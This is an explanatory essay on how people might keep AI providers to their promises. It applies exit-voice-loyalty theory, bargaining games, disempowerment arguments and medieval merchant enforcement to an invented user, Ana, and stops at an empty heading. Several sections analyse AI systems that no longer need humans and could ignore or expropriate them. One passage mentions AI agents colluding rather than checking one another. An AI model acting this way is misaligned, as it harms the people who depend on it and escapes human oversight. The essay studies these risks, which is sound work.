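# Can people hold an AI provider to its promises? Exit, voice, rival AIs and retained assets

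## The problem: rights against a provider that may not need you

An AI provider is whoever supplies AI services that people depend on. Today's providers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but some writers think AI systems themselves could one day fill the role, in an economy where human work has little economic value. Providers make promises in contracts, privacy policies and public commitments, and the law imposes further duties. Whether people can hold a provider to these promises and duties depends partly on what they can do to it when it breaks them. Economists and political scientists studied the same question about railways, political parties and governments long before it arose for AI.

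Ana, an invented example, kept the books for a chain of garages until software took over the job. She now lives on a monthly payment that her AI provider promised to people in her position. She gets medical advice through the same account, because the local clinic sends routine questions there. She also uses it to file her tax return and her claims for housing support, because the town office accepts them no other way. One spring the provider cuts the payment by a third and moves her to a cheaper medical service, although the agreement she signed rules out both changes.

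So Ana has a right, in the ordinary sense that somebody owes her something, but it is hard to enforce. She can complain, but the provider's own AI will read the complaint. She can sue if she finds the money for a lawyer, or she can ask an AI to draft the claim, but the only AI she has belongs to the provider. If she wins, an official still has to collect on the judgment. She can leave, but she can't take her medical history or her file at the town office with her. Her right is still valid after all this, but the provider loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

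Leverage is the ability to make the provider worse off if it breaks its obligations, which gives it a reason to keep them. A provider may keep its word without such pressure, out of decency or because its designers built it that way, but people need leverage for the times when neither is enough.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most of the vocabulary here comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which is about what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state that serves them gets worse. They can exit by buying elsewhere, resigning, emigrating, or withdrawing their money, data or work. Or they can use voice, which is any attempt to change what the organisation does, from grumbling to rioting. Hirschman thought economists noticed only exit and political scientists only voice. He used "loyalty" to mean the attachment that makes some people stay and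 speak up when they could leave.

Hirschman's book grew out of a case in which easy exit failed to make an organisation behave better. In the 1960s the Nigerian state railway was losing freight to lorries, even groundnuts that had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports, a long, heavy haul that should have favoured rail. Competition did not push the managers to improve, because they could count on the public treasury to cover their losses. Easy exit also weakened voice, because the shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained the most, were the first to switch to lorries. Hirschman concluded that the railway might have come under more pressure to reform if its customers had had nowhere else to go.

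Other researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. Hirschman (1980), in a review essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and first published in 1974, described a study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War. Provinces that sent few emigrants abroad had a strong socialist vote and militant labour, and provinces that sent many had less of both. The provinces also had different systems of land tenure, and the study attributed poor people's choice to organise or emigrate to that difference. A 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, found that Black residents, whom segregated housing kept from moving, were more likely than white residents of similar status to respond to neighbourhood problems with political action.

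In the same essay, Hirschman withdrew his book's assumption that exit is more or less easy unless loyalty holds people back. He now saw that it can be hard for anyone. A firm that has spent months teaching a specialised supplier what it needs must start again with the next one. Ana would face the same problem if she left a system that has handled years of her medical questions.

A supplier also learns little from exit if unhappy customers merely circulate among several equally bad suppliers, each gaining new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Three AI companies with the same poor terms could trade complaining customers for years. Hirschman also thought voice more useful than exit when neither side quite knows what good service would look like. His example was a patient with a vague complaint, who is probably better off helping the doctor work towards an answer than changing doctors at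 the first disappointment. Medical advice from an AI looks like a service of that kind, which weakens the case for relying on competition alone to keep providers honest.

A threat to leave can fail for two reasons, which *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) distinguishes in a formal game between a citizen and a government. First, the citizen may have no good alternative. Her threat is credible only if leaving is better for her than staying and accepting the loss. Second, the government may not mind if she leaves. It is dependent on her if it values her staying more than what it could take from her. Otherwise it is independent of her, or "autonomous" in the paper's terminology.

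The same definitions fit a provider. Suppose Ana's business brings her provider 50 dollars a month, and cutting her payment saves it 300. The provider is then independent of her and can ignore her, however good her alternatives are. The Nigerian railway was independent of its shippers in much the same way, because the treasury backed it. Clark and colleagues also use "loyalty" in a colder sense than Hirschman did. In their game it means staying and accepting the loss, which people do because they are powerless to do anything else.

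A person with no leverage over a provider may still benefit from third-party enforcement, in which someone other than the victim punishes a breach. The third party could be a court that orders damages, a trading partner that stops dealing with a cheat, or possibly another AI system. Much of consumer protection already works this way, since hardly any single customer can hurt a large company. But the third party needs its own reason to act and its own leverage over the provider.

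### Why AI raises the question

Companies broke promises before AI, but AI may reduce how much powerful organisations need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but in this account more of it comes from being necessary. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so the economy has mostly consisted of people making things for other people. States have needed their citizens' taxes, work and military service. They have also needed much voluntary compliance, because no government has the resources to force everybody all the time, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police.

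If AI does the work, these ties weaken together. Strikes lose their force when an employer can replace strikers with AI. Boycotts become less effective as households' share of spending power shrinks. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, productive or content.

The argument also applies to enforcers. People write, interpret and carry out laws, and a clerk, judge or soldier can balk at an order. Kulveit and colleagues count that discretion among the things that have kept institutions tied to human interests, and it could disappear if AI systems take over these jobs. Ana would then lose both her own bargaining power and the official who might have enforced her judgment.

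In his essay, Hirschman proposed, half seriously, that a state can control only two of three things: how much people leave, how much they protest, and how much repression it must use. Fidel Castro wanted little protest and did not want an all-powerful secret police, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of Cubans leave. This limit holds only because repression burdens the ruler. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make cheap automated surveillance and policing possible. That would remove much of the burden, and a government could then stop both the leaving and the protest.

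If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, that would help people pay their rent, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Ana would have the same difficulty with the government that she has with the provider.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is an argument from mechanisms and historical comparison, and nobody has yet observed the outcome it warns of. Its weakest step seems to be the inference that if people are needed, their interests will be served. Slave plantations needed their workers completely and treated them abominably. Being needed helps people only when they can withhold what others need, so exit and dependence have to be considered together.

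Countries that depend on oil revenue complicate the claim. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a "token tax" on AI, compares AI-funded governments to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf states support the comparison for a different reason, which is that a government with its own income can be generous to its citizens while they have few ways to make it continue.

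Poverty and powerlessness are therefore separate dangers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows that people could remain numerous and prosperous yet permanently lose any say over where civilisation goes. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that say, so even a little remaining leverage could matter a good deal.

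Nobody has to be fooled for this to happen. Ana may understand her situation fully and still not get her money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a more personal kind of disempowerment, in which relying on a chatbot distorts what someone believes or values, and treats the structural kind as more permanent and pervasive.

### Customers now, and perhaps bystanders later

Today's provider is a company that needs paying customers, staff, investors and permission to operate. Whether a provider needs people depends on which people, so it can do without Ana but still need a million people like her, if they can act together. It is also subject to courts and governments that humans still run.

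In an AI-run economy, AI systems would do most of the work, trade largely with one another and control much of the wealth, while people contributed little. A boycott by people who buy almost nothing would have little effect, and a court order would matter only if there were still some way to enforce it. Evidence from companies that depend on subscriptions does not carry over to this economy without an argument, because cancelled subscriptions threaten those companies' income. In an intermediate case, which may arrive sooner, people still run the company, but it earns nearly all its money from other businesses and governments and very little from households.

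### What leverage might remain

The candidates are these.

- People can leave, or withdraw their money, data or work, which hurts a provider that lives on them.
- They can protest, vote or negotiate, and this may work through a government even when the provider itself would not listen.
- Courts can award damages or order a provider to perform, for as long as somebody is there to carry out the order.
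- Rival AI systems might punish a provider that cheats humans, most plausibly when they rely on the same rules themselves.
- Reputation, meaning what others infer from an agent's record and how they treat it as a result, might cost a promise-breaker its future partners.
- Retained assets, the land, shares and other valuables that people still own after AI has replaced most human work, would give them something to sell or refuse to sell, if anyone respected their title.
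- An advocate AI, an agent that negotiates for one person, might get better terms than she could get alone.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole list. Formal argument can show when a threat to leave, or a rival's threat to punish, would change a provider's behaviour. It can be applied to an AI-run economy that does not yet exist, but it cannot show that its assumptions will hold there.

Historical cases show what happened to people's rights and property when rulers found other sources of income or force. Those rulers still needed human soldiers and clerks, so the cases may make the future look safer than it is. Experiments with AI agents can measure how well current models bargain on someone's behalf, and whether they punish cheats or instead collude with agents they were supposed to compete with or check. But the markets in these experiments are usually small and artificial, and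 later models may behave differently. Subscription figures, protests and lawsuits involve real companies with real money at stake, but they rarely show exactly why a company gave way, and so far they all concern providers that still have customers to lose.

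## Theory: a game of exit and voice, and why dependence decides it

Clark and colleagues wrote their game about a citizen and a government, but almost nothing in it is specific to governments. One side has taken something, the other wants it back, and each can foresee what the other will do. That describes Ana and her provider well enough. The game applies to both a company that relies on subscription income and an AI-run economy, though the numbers in the two cases may be very different.

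### The game

The game begins after the provider has taken a benefit from the person. That benefit is worth 1, and every other number in the game is a multiple of it. For Ana, 1 stands for the 300 dollars a month she has lost.

She has three options. If she leaves, she gets E, the value of her best alternative relative to staying and accepting the loss. If she stays and says nothing, she gets 0. She can also use voice, where c measures the effort, money or risk involved. The provider then either returns the benefit or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. Her staying is worth L to the provider.

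| What happens | Person gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the provider gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the provider ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the provider ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

We solve a game like this by starting at the end. Suppose Ana has complained and the provider has ignored her. She has lost c whether she leaves or stays, so she leaves if E is above 0 and stays if it isn't.

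The provider chooses one step earlier. If it knows that she will stay anyway, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her however much it values her. If it knows that she will leave if ignored, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1.

On her first move, Ana complains if she could leave and the provider depends on her. She gets the benefit back and ends up with 1 − c. If her alternative is worth more than 1 − c, though, she leaves without complaining, like the rich parents who could have forced a public school to improve but send their children to a private one. If she could leave but L is 1 or less, she would lose c by complaining and change nothing, so she leaves. If she can't leave, she keeps quiet.

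The provider therefore gives way only if E is above 0 and L is above 1. Ana's business is worth 50 dollars a month, so her L is only 50/300, or about 0.17.

In Clark and colleagues' game, a complaint works only because the person might leave. They think Hirschman had this backwards when he argued that people decide whether to leave partly by judging whether a complaint would work.

### Power that nobody sees

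It seems odd for a provider to take a benefit it will have to give back. Clark and colleagues address this by extending the model so that the government first decides whether to take anything, and a complaint also harms the government. In this version, a dependent government leaves people alone if they have a credible exit, because they would either complain and make it give the benefit back, or leave. It still takes from people who can't leave, and an independent government takes from everybody.

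Nobody complains in this version, because powerful people get what they want without asking and powerless people know that asking is useless. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "to be, not to be seen".

If an AI provider's customers never protest, they may have a lot of power over it or very little. Their silence also doesn't show whether the provider depends on them, because a provider ignores customers who can't leave whether or not it needs them. East Germany's rulers looked fairly independent of their citizens until a way out opened in 1989. The same problem affects any study of protests and lawsuits against AI companies, because the cases where customers had the most power may never have become disputes.

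In reality people do protest, and they are often ignored. Clark and colleagues explain this by uncertainty, because some people wrongly believe that the government needs them. Uncertainty can also help people who cannot leave, because they can bluff. Suppose the provider thinks there is a probability q that Ana will leave if it ignores her. Ignoring her is then worth 1 + (1 − q)L on average, and giving way is worth L, so the provider gives way if qL is above 1. If L is 2, it gives way only if it thinks she is more likely than not to leave.

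Clark and colleagues advise people without a credible exit to avoid revealing that they lack one. Ana can hardly follow that advice, because her provider handles so much of her life that it could probably estimate her E better than she can. Bluffing may be one of the first kinds of leverage that people lose to AI, well before the economy stops needing them.

### What automation does to L

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Computers eventually take on all the work that growth depends on. People may still have jobs, and their wages stay above zero, because a person who does a job frees computing power for other uses. But no employer will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the work. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income falls towards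 zero.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. At the top of that range, eight billion brains would together perform fewer than 10^28.

A positive wage does not by itself give a worker leverage. If her work is worth exactly what she earns, her employer is no worse off when she leaves, because the saved wage offsets the lost work. Workers have traditionally gained leverage by stopping together. If half of all workers stopped today, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse, because human skill and machines multiply each other's output. Once computers can do all the essential work, human output is only added to theirs. A million workers who walk out then do about a million times the damage of one and save their employers a million wages, so a general strike would lose most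 of its special force.

Customers can't rely on their numbers either. A million people in Ana's position bring their provider 50 million dollars a month, but cheating them saves it 300 million, so L is still 0.17. Acting together raises L if losing everyone at once does the provider disproportionate harm, perhaps by alarming its lenders, or if customers it hasn't cheated also threaten to leave. Clark and colleagues set aside the difficulty of organising, and say that overcoming it may be necessary for influence but is far from sufficient.

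Combining does help people when the provider could otherwise replace each of them with another. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI and finds that if an AI can get something from any of several identical groups, none of them gains from supplying it, however badly the AI needs it. The groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had if talks had failed. A coalition that controlled the whole supply would do better, but the leverage would belong to that coalition. It might be a few owners of chip factories or data centres, and everyone else would depend on how those owners treated them.

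Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In his model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce things the old way. That zone is an exit option in the game. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce inputs such as land and energy, although he expects AI to expand their supply. He also assumes a competitive market that pays everyone for what they contribute, so his model leaves out a provider that breaks its word. If L is near zero, a good exit option limits what people lose but gives such a provider no reason to keep its promises.

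### Adding someone who punishes

The original game has only two players. The extension here, which is not in Clark and colleagues' paper, adds a third party that may punish the provider for ignoring a complaint. P is the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it happens. A one-in-ten chance of a 2,400-dollar fine is an expected penalty of 240 dollars, so P is 0.8 in Ana's case.

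If Ana would leave, the provider now gets 1 − P by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way when L + P is above 1. If she would stay, it gets 1 + L − P by ignoring her and still gets L by giving way. L cancels, so the provider gives way only when P alone is above 1.

Suppose P = 0.8 and Ana is a slightly better customer than before, worth 90 dollars a month, so L = 0.3. Complaining is 30 dollars' worth of trouble for her, so c = 0.1. Suppose first that she has a decent alternative, with E = 0.2. The provider gets 0.2 if it ignores her and 0.3 if it gives way, so it gives way. Ana ends up with 0.9, compared with 0.2 if she had left. Both her business and the penalty were needed to make the provider give way.

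Now suppose that E is below 0, because moving her records would be worse than putting up with the cut. The provider knows that she will stay. It gets 0.5 by ignoring her (1 + 0.3 − 0.8) and 0.3 by giving way, so it ignores her. She can foresee this, so she doesn't bother to complain. The same court and the same fine no longer protect her. To do so, the expected fine would have to be above 300 dollars, so that the provider would lose money by breaching. A regulator who based fines on what protects customers who can easily leave would set them too low to protect customers like her.

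If the provider is unsure whether she would leave, it listens only when qL + P is above 1, where q is the chance it assigns to her leaving. With these numbers, q would have to be above two thirds. If L is close to zero, as it might be in an AI-run economy, the provider listens only when P is above 1, whether or not the user has a way out.

The penalty must also depend on how the provider responds to the complaint. Clark and colleagues leave the damage that voice does to the government out of their basic game, because the government suffers it whether or not it gives way. Paying Ana can't undo a week of bad headlines that the provider has already had, but it would end a picket that stays outside the data centre until she is paid, so only the picket's pressure counts towards P. A fixed fine for the original breach, owed even if the provider makes amends, might deter it from cutting Ana's payment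 but gives it no reason to restore the money afterwards.

Mohseni arrives at a similar sum by another route. In that model, humans and an AI divide a stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them better off than they were before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

where x is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, 1 − θ is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without their cooperation, and γ is the further fraction they could destroy if bargaining failed. The two sources of leverage add up, as L and P do. Suppose people need a tenth of all resources. If the AI would lose a fifth of its output without them, there is room for a deal. If it would lose only a twentieth, they must also be able to do damage worth more than another twentieth.

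Because Mohseni measures γ against everything the AI can produce, the same damage matters less as the AI becomes more capable. In Ana's game, the damage is measured against what the provider takes. If the provider learns to make ten times as much from the same land or money, a fixed fine becomes a tenth as large relative to what it makes.

One objection is that a hugely productive economy could keep people in comfort with a tiny share of its output. Mohseni agrees that it could, but replies that this doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to do it. Mohseni is assuming that the AI can always use more resources, and admits that this may be false. An AI with modest aims might leave people and their belongings alone. People also don't need leverage over an AI that cares enough about them.

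Laws that still bound an AI after people had lost their leverage would also solve the problem, but something would have to enforce them. Mohseni points out that the enforcer would be either another AI or a constraint built into the first one. The size of P depends on what could give another AI a reason to punish, which is a separate question.

### Do trapped people protest better?

In the game, people who can't leave have no voice worth using. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a 2022 paper by the political scientist Leonard Schoppa, argues that this is wrong for a large part of politics. Clark and colleagues take organised groups as given, but people have to organise first, and they do it best when they have nowhere else to go. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, nobody can switch to a substitute, so everyone has the same grievance and knows that everyone else does. People who stay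 put also form the ties with neighbours and workmates that make organising possible.

Schoppa therefore expects leaders to respond to the threat of exit when leaving is easy, and to organised anger when leaving is impossible. He expects them to respond less in between, when leaving is too hard to be much of a threat but still feasible enough to draw off people who would otherwise have organised. He places school vouchers and markets with a handful of suppliers in this middle range. The market for AI services could well belong there too, since it has a few large providers and switching between them is tedious but feasible.

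Schoppa's curve is a hypothesis, and he asks for experiments to test it. Some support comes from companies that need customers. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman's *Exit Tweets and Loyalty* examined tweets to large US airlines. Complaints rose when punctuality fell, and they rose most where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to answer customers in those markets. So people with fewer alternatives did speak up more. But a reply costs an airline much less than a refund, and an airline that dominates an airport has a lot of future business to lose there, so L may explain part of the result.

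Schoppa's account poses a difficulty for people facing an AI provider because it also requires the leader to want something from them. He concedes that if the two sides are fighting over a fixed sum and both know the facts, an organised group must still be able to withhold something. He then relaxes each of those assumptions.

First he drops the assumption that the ruler knows the facts. A ruler who is unsure how high the price of water can go may double it, then triple it, and pull back at the first signs of organisation. Protest gives the ruler information, but the ruler wants it because a rebellion would do harm, so this case already includes a P. A provider with nothing to fear from its users could see the same signs and carry on.

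Schoppa then drops the assumption that the two sides are dividing a fixed sum. Even a greedy king does not want his peasants to eat the seed corn, because he means to tax them again next year. Schoppa cites research on farming societies which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils if they had trouble judging how much tax people could bear. An elected government has more interests in common with its citizens than a king has with his peasants. But a common interest of this kind is a form of dependence. The king listens to his peasants because he needs next year's harvest, and he would have less reason to listen if machines grew it.

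Schoppa's argument is strongest when the harm is a mistake. Hirschman had in mind accidental decline that managers would fix if they knew about it, whereas Clark and colleagues assume that the government took the benefit on purpose. If an update accidentally makes Ana's medical service give bad advice, her complaint may work even though she has no leverage. But the provider already knows about the harm if it cut her payment deliberately to save 300 dollars, so she gives it no new information by complaining. People who cannot leave can protest successfully without causing the provider any loss, but only when it already has some reason to care how they are doing.

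Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) helps show how much of Schoppa's point still holds under automation. In the model, leaders and members divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get a and the leaders get b. Because a + b is less than 1, both sides can gain from an agreement. The leaders make unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a. Organised members can bargain, and they split the gains from agreement equally with the leaders, so they get (1 + a − b)/2 before subtracting the cost of organising. Organising is worthwhile if that cost is below (1 − a − b)/2.

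If a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, organised members get 0.45 and unorganised ones get 0.2, so people will put up to 0.25 worth of effort into organising. If they lose their way out, a falls to 0 and they will put in up to 0.35. This fits Schoppa's claim that trapped people organise more readily, although once organised they get only 0.35 instead of 0.45. If a stays at 0 but the leaders barely notice when people go, b rises to 0.95 and organised members get 0.025, so they won't organise unless it takes almost no effort.

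Gehlbach thinks something like this happened in Russia in the 1990s, when many employers paid wages months late and workers often put up with it quietly. Late pay was concentrated among firms that dominated their local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving. Those workers were about as trapped as Schoppa's argument could require, but they had little to gain by bargaining. People trapped with a provider that doesn't need them look more like these workers than like citizens rioting over water.

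Gehlbach also differs from Clark and colleagues on loyalty, following Hirschman in treating it as an attachment. If loyalty acts as a tax on exit, making people reluctant to leave, it always makes them worse off. The leaders can offer them less, and even if the attachment finally pushes them to organise, they bear the burden of doing so. If loyalty acts as a subsidy to voice, making people readier to fight for improvements, it may help them. A user who can't face losing a familiar chatbot is an example of the first kind of loyalty, and one who feels responsible for making it better for everybody may be an example of the second.

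In this model, leaders always gain by making it harder for people to organise, but not always by making it harder to leave. People who can't leave will accept less, but they are also more likely to organise. If this carries over to AI companies, difficult complaint procedures should be more common than barriers to leaving, and a company might prefer that its angriest customers leave.

### When a way out weakens the punishers

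A better alternative can hurt the person who has it when people rely on one another to punish rule-breaking, though it never does in the cases discussed so far. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, studied federations, whose member governments keep the common rules partly because the others would retaliate if they didn't. Retaliation, such as a round of trade barriers, hurts everyone, including those who carry it out, so a member that could manage tolerably outside the federation may prefer to leave when it starts.

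Suppose membership is worth 10 to each member in normal times and 6 at the start of a period of retaliation, while independence is worth 7. Nobody would leave in normal times. But once retaliation begins, members would rather leave, so the union has to soften it until staying is worth at least 7. Softer retaliation deters less cheating, and everyone ends up worse off than if leaving had been impossible. If independence is worth 9, it may be impossible to soften retaliation enough, and the union breaks up although all its members preferred it. Independence does no harm if it is worth less than 6, since members would stay even during retaliation, and if it is worth more than 10, they have good reason to leave.

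Bednar's members are equals who can all punish one another, so the result applies to the people or AI systems that are supposed to punish a provider, but not directly to the provider and its customers. Suppose thousands of users agree to go without their provider's services until it restores Ana's payment. Those who can move to a passable rival will be tempted to switch and forget about Ana. AI systems that had agreed to stop trading with cheats could likewise drift away from a sanction that hurts them too. A decent alternative raises E for the person who has it and may lower P for everyone else.

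Bednar recommends that members of a worthwhile union make leaving as hard as possible. Users could sensibly do this among themselves, for instance by each paying a deposit that they forfeit if they abandon the boycott. But they would be unwise to bind themselves to the provider, because they would give up whatever E and L still bring them without adding to P.

### Making promises stick before dependence ends

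L stays fixed throughout each of these games, but automation may lower it year by year. A provider that needs people now may promise to treat them well later, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer needs them. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem between rulers and investors. Investors who expect a ruler to stop depending on them may withdraw their money at once. To keep the money, rulers sometimes accept institutions that will limit them later.

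Mohseni applies this to AI. People who can still halt the move to more capable and independent systems may halt it because they expect bad terms afterwards, even where both sides would have gained from going ahead. A binding commitment about the later division would prevent that loss. But it would have to bind a party that may one day outthink its enforcers, and its terms will reflect each side's bargaining power when they agreed on it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments while people still have leverage. In terms of Ana's game, people would use L while it is still large to get a P that might last. A customer whose L has already fallen to 0.17 would now find it hard to do this alone.

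## Theory: would other AIs punish a breach against humans?

Ana can't leave her provider, so in the extended game the provider restores her money only if it would lose more by ignoring her. A court might impose a large enough penalty. If the courts are too slow or too weak, the provider's trading partners might punish it instead by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks promises. Merchants have disciplined one another this way, and some writers hope that AIs will do the same in a world they share with people. The evidence for this mechanism comes from game theory and human trade. It bears mostly on an AI-run economy, where a provider's important partners would be other AIs.

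### Keeping promises without a state

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) starts with medieval merchants who meet at a fair and exchange promises about later deliveries. If both are honest, each earns 1. If one cheats an honest partner, he earns more than 1 and the partner loses money. If both cheat, neither earns anything. The local court can't punish a merchant who cheats and then leaves town.

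Two merchants who trade every month have a reason to be honest, because each would lose the other's business by cheating. Merchants who rarely meet the same partner twice can also have a reason to be honest if a cheat's next partner punishes him for cheating someone else, but that partner has to know about it. In a version of the model where no two traders meet twice and nobody knows a partner's past, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

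The paper's solution is a judge who keeps records but can't force anyone to pay. Milgrom and his co-authors call this judge the law merchant, which is also the name for the commercial customs of the period. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. After the deal, a victim can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made that check. The judge then orders the cheat to pay damages. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judgment stays on his record and nobody will deal honestly with him again.

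This works only if each person gains by doing their part. Traders check records because they couldn't complain if they didn't, so their partners would cheat them. Victims complain because they expect to collect damages, and cheats pay because their future trade is worth more than the money. Traders with no stake in the quarrel shun a cheat who hasn't paid, because he has no good name left to protect and would cheat them too.

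The arrangement can work even when its costs are high. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal. Checking a record costs a third of an honest deal's profit, making a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any compensation is lost in the transfer. Traders still stay honest if they value the next period's income at least 90% as much as current income.

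Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, points out that the system needs little information. A trader only has to know whether his partner has an unpaid judgment, so a blockchain that records every transaction would hold more than necessary. A cheat can also escape the sanction by paying the judgment. This would suit Ana better than a permanent black mark, because her provider could keep its partners by restoring her money.

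Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that strangers can keep one another honest without a judge, even when each knows only his own experience. A victim stops cooperating with everyone he meets, his partners do the same, and eventually people stop cooperating with the original cheat too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, call this contagion. But Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori considered such a system brittle, because a minor disturbance can destroy honest trade. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, argues that if members are even slightly uncertain about one another, the community needs to sanction particular people and communicate a lot to direct those sanctions.

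Contagion would be especially little use to Ana, because if she stopped cooperating with everyone, the breakdown in cooperation would start in a part of the economy where AIs may do hardly any business.

### Did medieval merchants really do this?

The Champagne fairs inspired the law merchant model, but the historical record suggests they worked differently. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people.

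The counts also used exclusion. After Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. He had good reason to protect visiting merchants, since the fairs brought him a large income. The owner of an AI-run market would have much less reason to protect people who buy very little from it.

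A better case for reputation comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders prevented this by forming a coalition whose members hired only each other as agents, and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later traded on his own account, members who cheated him did not count as cheats.

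In Greif's model, merchants join in the punishment out of self-interest. An agent known for cheating has less future work to lose, so a merchant must pay him more to keep him honest. Merchants therefore prefer to hire someone with a clean record, whether or not they care about the victim.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) describes merchants with no part in the quarrel, some as far away as Sicily, cutting ties with Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. The money probably came from the estate of a Sicilian trader who had died in Jerusalem. The dead man couldn't punish anybody himself, so this is the kind of protection Ana needs. But the other merchants could easily imagine dying abroad with their own goods in an agent's hands. Abūn still had trouble finding partners after he cleared his name, so the merchants may have punished an innocent man.

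Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, denied that any such coalition existed. They showed that Maghribi traders registered contracts in court, took debt disputes to Jewish and Muslim authorities, and did business with Muslims and Christians. News also travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. And traders didn't believe everything they heard. One told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said.

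Greif replied that he had always said the traders used courts. He questioned whether courts could keep an overseas agent honest, and counted only four legal disputes about agents in the secondary works his critics cited. His critics had also said that Abūn's accusers took him to a court of law, but Greif said the word in the letter means any place where people gather, such as a reception hall.

Edwards and Ogilvie had softened their position in the 2012 version of their article, which Greif was answering. They accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Greif rejected that version too, and still held that a trader's reputation in the whole group had been particularly important. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the letters and concluded that reputation could have supported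 the trade with little or no help from public courts.

Reputation clearly helped keep the Maghribi traders honest, though how much it could have done alone is disputed. The coalition's membership rule is more worrying for Ana than that dispute, because by Greif's own definition a member lost his place for cheating another member. Muslims and Christians who dealt with the Maghribis had to rely on courts or on the value of their repeat business, and people in an AI-run economy might have neither.

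### What a provider would lose

Milgrom and his co-authors' condition for honest trade can be adapted to an AI provider by leaving out the judge's fees and allowing for partners who don't respond. The provider keeps its word if

g ≤ s × v × d/(1 − d)

where g is its one-off gain from breaking the promise and v is the value per period of its trade with other AIs. The discount factor, d, is the value of income next period as a fraction of the same income now, and s is the share of partners who learn of the breach and stop trading with it. The last term, d/(1 − d), is what an income of 1 per period is worth today if it starts next period and never ends. In Ana's game, P is the right-hand side divided by g.

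Suppose, purely for illustration, that g = 10, v = 1 and d = 0.95. Then d/(1 − d) is 19, so the provider would lose 19 from a complete boycott and 9.5 from a boycott by half its partners. To deter the breach, s must be at least 10/19, or about 0.53.

A small change in d makes a big difference. If d is 0.9, the provider loses only 9 from a complete boycott and breaks its promise anyway. If d is 0.99, a boycott by just over a tenth of its partners is enough to make it keep its promise. An AI has a low d if it expects that it will soon be shut down or be strong enough to manage without partners.

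The value of v should include only trade that the provider can't replace. If the provider can sell to somebody else at nearly the same price, it loses only the difference.

The condition is harder to meet for larger breaches. If the provider could gain 20 by cheating twice as many people, s would have to be 1.05, so even a complete boycott would not deter it. The most profitable breach would be taking everything that people own. But that would alarm the provider's partners far more than cutting Ana's payment, so s might rise with g.

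### Three conditions for protecting people

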